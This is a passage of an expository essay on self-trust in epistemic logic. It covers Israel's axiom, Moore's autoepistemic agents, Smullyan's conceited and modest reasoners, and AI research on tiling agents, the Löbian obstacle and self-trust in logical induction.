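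A man who has never consciously suspected his business partner of cheating may wonder whether he has begun to suspect it without noticing. He may well refuse to assume that if he does suspect it, the partner is a cheat. If he knew for certain that he didn't suspect it, he could accept this conditional without arrogance, because its "if" clause would be false.

Instead of the full schema, Israel proposed LP → ¬L¬LP, "if I believe P, then I do not believe that I do not believe it". He reached it through a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore (not the Moore of autoepistemic logic). The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, but it would be strange for the speaker to believe it.

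Israel's method was to take a principle that is too strong to accept and require only that the agent not believe its negation. The principle here is P → LP, which makes the agent believe every truth:

1. The negation of P → LP is P ∧ ¬LP, so the agent must not believe P ∧ ¬LP.
2. Believing a conjunction amounts to believing both parts, so the agent must not believe both P and ¬LP.
3. This is equivalent to LP → ¬L¬LP.

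Applied to LP → P, the same method requires that the agent never believe "I believe P, but P is false". Israel's axiom already implies this. Suppose that an agent believes both LP and ¬P:

1. The axiom excludes inconsistent beliefs. An agent that believed both P and ¬P would believe everything, including ¬LP, although it believed P.
2. The agent can work this out too, so from LP it infers ¬L¬P.
3. But the agent believes ¬P, so the axiom forbids it to believe ¬L¬P.

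Israel's agent therefore never believes both that it holds a particular belief and that the belief is false. He used a three-world model to show that such an agent can still decline to endorse its beliefs in advance. In world 1 the agent considers worlds 2 and 3 possible, and in worlds 2 and 3 it considers only world 3 possible. The proposition p is false only in world 2.

In world 2 the agent falsely believes p. In world 1 it has no opinion about p, but it considers world 2 possible, so it considers it possible that it falsely believes p. It therefore does not believe Lp → p. The new axiom holds throughout the model because in every world the agent considers world 3 possible, and in world 3 it considers possible only worlds that it also considers possible in every other world.

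A consistent agent of Moore's kind also satisfies Israel's axiom, so the two accounts agree that an agent should not distrust its particular beliefs. Israel's version seems closer to what we expect of a sensible person, who does not claim to be right about opinions she may not know she has. Moore's agent knows every opinion it has, so it learns nothing from the additional instances it accepts.

Konolige found a similar limit when he studied the principle that an agent never believes both P and ¬P. He added this principle to his ideally grounded logics, in which an agent may assume only that it lacks certain beliefs about the world, and found that the same belief sets were acceptable. He concluded that the agent could not detect an incoherence in its beliefs by reasoning about them.

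### Conceited and modest reasoners

In his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if it believes LP → P for every P, and modest if it believes LP → P only when it already believes P.

A consistent agent of Moore's kind is conceited, meaning that it believes LP → P for every P. It is not modest, because a modest agent believes LP → P only when it believes P, and this agent believes L⊥ → ⊥ without believing the contradiction ⊥. A reasoner that is both conceited and modest believes everything. Peano arithmetic is modest by Löb's theorem, so if it is consistent, it is not conceited.

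The names are amusing, but they suggest faults and virtues that the agents may not have. Moore's agent is called conceited only because it knows what it does not believe.

Smullyan's use of "stable" can also cause confusion. In *Forever Undecided* a reasoner is stable if it believes P whenever it believes LP. A stable set in Stalnaker's sense satisfies this condition and others. If all of Peano arithmetic's theorems are true, it is stable in Smullyan's sense, because it proves P whenever it proves □P. It is not stable in Stalnaker's sense, because it does not prove ¬□P for the sentences it fails to prove.

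The difference matters because one of Smullyan's results might seem to show that Moore's agent is impossible. It concerns reasoners of what he calls type 4. They know propositional logic and draw the consequences of their beliefs, they believe LP whenever they believe P, and they know all this about themselves. It also requires the reasoner to be reflexive, which means that for every Q there is some P for which it believes P ↔ (LP → Q). If such a reasoner is stable in Smullyan's sense and believes that it is, it is inconsistent:

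1. The reasoner believes LLQ → LQ for every Q, since this is what believing in its own stability means.
2. Löb's theorem applies to reflexive reasoners of type 4, so the reasoner believes LQ.
3. Because it is stable, it believes Q, and Q could be anything.

Moore's agent is of type 4, is stable in both senses, and believes LLQ → LQ for every Q. It avoids inconsistency because it is not reflexive. A reflexive agent believes, for every Q, some sentence of the form P ↔ (LP → Q). As shown in the earlier comparison with Löb's proof, a consistent stable set contains such a sentence only if it also contains Q.

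Smullyan often supplied the self-reference with a story. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k mean that the speaker is a knight. If the visitor accepts the rules of the island, he believes k ↔ ¬Lk. Suppose that he is also conceited:

1. He believes Lk → k.
2. He believes k → ¬Lk, so he also believes Lk → ¬Lk, which is equivalent to ¬Lk.
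3. From ¬Lk and the equivalence he infers k.

He now believes that the native is a knight and also believes that he does not believe it. If he notices his first belief, he contradicts himself.

Moore's agent would be in the position Carla was in when her friends promised to throw her a party if and only if she did not expect one. It cannot accept k ↔ ¬Lk and remain a consistent ideal reasoner, so it must doubt the rules of the island. But if it does not believe that the native is a knight, the native has told the truth, and any bystander can see this. The agent's conceit is harmless only because the agent fails to believe something true. Moore's restricted language makes such cases rare but not impossible, and Perlis showed that the problem returns in richer modal languages.

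### When the brother turns up

Even if the agent's self-trust is in order today, it may not last, because L, like "I am hungry", always concerns the present.

Suppose that Moore, who had concluded from p → Lp that he has no older brother (¬p), finds out that he does have one. He adds p to his premises and gives up ¬p. The brother exists throughout, but some of the formulas change their truth values:

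| Formula | Before he finds out | After he finds out |
|---|---|---|
| p | true | true |
| Lp | false | true |
| p → Lp | false | true |
| L¬p → ¬p | false | true |
| Lp → p | true | true |

Before the discovery, Moore's beliefs were sound but his premise was false, so soundness did not guarantee that his beliefs were true. He accepted L¬p → ¬p ("if I believe that I have no older brother, I have none"), which was also false. Both the premise and this formula became true when he changed his mind, because L then referred to his new beliefs.

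His new beliefs are sound with respect to his new premises, but this does not follow from the soundness of his old beliefs. That soundness applied only to interpretations of the old belief set, all of which make Lp false. Every interpretation of the new set makes Lp true, so the two sets have no interpretations in common. The old premise does not support his new belief in p either, because p → Lp would now be true even if he had no brother.

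More worryingly, discovering the mistake does not make Moore doubt similar conclusions. Suppose he also had the premise q → Lq, where q means "I have an older sister", and had concluded that he has no older sister. After learning about his brother, he still has this premise and still does not believe q, so he draws the same conclusion with the same confidence, whereas most people who discovered one unknown sibling would start to wonder about others.

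Moore's agent can drop q → Lq, but the logic gives it no reason to. Its language cannot express "I used to believe that I had no older brother". The rule that misled it, p → Lp, is now true and looks reliable.

One can reply that people act on their current beliefs, so they only need to trust those. Similarly, "I am hungry" is not a faulty statement just because it leaves open whether the speaker will be hungry tomorrow. When its premises change, the agent can look for a new stable expansion, which will be sound if it exists.

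That seems right but incomplete. The agent's way of forming beliefs is then what deserves lasting trust, and the agent can't say anything about it in Moore's language. The schema LP → P does not express trust in that method, since an agent with badly supported beliefs accepts the same schema.

When we add axioms to Peano arithmetic, such as the statement that it is consistent, □P still means that P is provable from the original axioms, and everything the original theory proved about □ remains a theorem. If a stronger theory endorses Peano arithmetic, that endorsement still holds when we add more axioms. But □ does not cover the new theorems, so we need a new provability symbol for each extension.

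### Trusting a later self

Trust is most useful when it lets someone rely on a judgment she cannot repeat. A cook who finds her note saying she has already salted the soup relies on what she believed an hour ago and does not taste it again. Moore's agent never uses LP → P this way, because it already believes P whenever it believes LP.

We can add an operator F to the language, where FP means "tomorrow I will believe P". Suppose that the agent's premises do not mention F, and treat each formula FP as another atom. The agent then believes FP → P only if it already believes P:

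1. If it does not believe P, some world in W makes P false.
2. We can change that world so that FP is true. This affects neither P nor the premises, because P cannot contain FP.
3. The changed world still satisfies the premises, so it also belongs to W. In that world FP → P is false.

The agent is therefore conceited about its current beliefs but modest about its later ones, because it knows what it does not believe now but not what it will believe later. Löb's theorem plays no part in this.

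The agent can adopt FP → P as a premise. Then, if it learned that it was going to believe P tomorrow, it could believe P today. But the premise can easily be false. A man on his way to a party may expect to be convinced at midnight that he is fit to drive, and he should not take this as evidence that he will be fit.

AI safety researchers have studied the same problem for machines that build their own successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is good, and it wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and the same rule. It can't foresee every proof its successor will find, so it needs a general assurance that if the successor proves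 an action good, the action is good. That means proving □P → P for conclusions P that it has not proved, which Löb's theorem rules out if the axioms are consistent. The paper calls this the Löbian obstacle. A strong theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, but if each agent builds a successor with weaker axioms, each generation can prove less than the one before. The paper offers technical ways around the obstacle but does not regard the underlying problem as solved.

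The obstacle depends on what we count as trust. LessWrong's page *Tiling Agents* assumes a deterministic logical system in which all the agents share the same axioms, and takes trust to mean a formal proof that a later agent's conclusions will be true. Moore's agent would not meet this standard either, because it accepts LP → P only for its own beliefs. It would need a separate premise about its successor's beliefs, just as it needs one about its own beliefs tomorrow.

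In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes more. If we treat these probabilities as market prices, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor has a property they call self-trust. On the assumption that it will give a sentence a probability above 80 per cent at some chosen later time, it now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 80 per cent, with an error that shrinks towards zero as it runs for longer. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold.

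This is much closer to the cook's trust in her note than LP → P is. The inductor defers to a judgment it has not yet reached when it sets its present probabilities. This deference also allows for error, since a sentence with a probability of 80 per cent may be false. However, the theorem covers only later stages of the same process, and its guarantee holds only in the long run.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, has proposed extending the question to two different inductors. According to *Abram Demski*, a project description from the research mentoring programme MATS, one inductor would represent human progress in science and philosophy, and the other progress in AI. The project would study when the first should trust the second. The theorem about self-trust doesn't settle this, because the two inductors may learn from different evidence and make different mistakes.

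Another approach, described in *Seeking Collaborators*, uses reflective oracles, theoretical devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Agents with such an oracle can form hypotheses about themselves and about similar agents. But nobody expects to build one, and the post points out that it would address only the easy case, where you can predict an agent's every action. The important and harder problem is to trust an agent when you can't work out in detail what it will do.

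*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens an assumption of this kind in a tiling theorem from 2025. The theorem assumes that the agent makes no error about which choice will turn out best in future. With an error of at most ε instead, no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving things alone. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agent will reach the exact result. For that, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the bound has to hold uniformly, because self-modification also changes what the agent will later observe.
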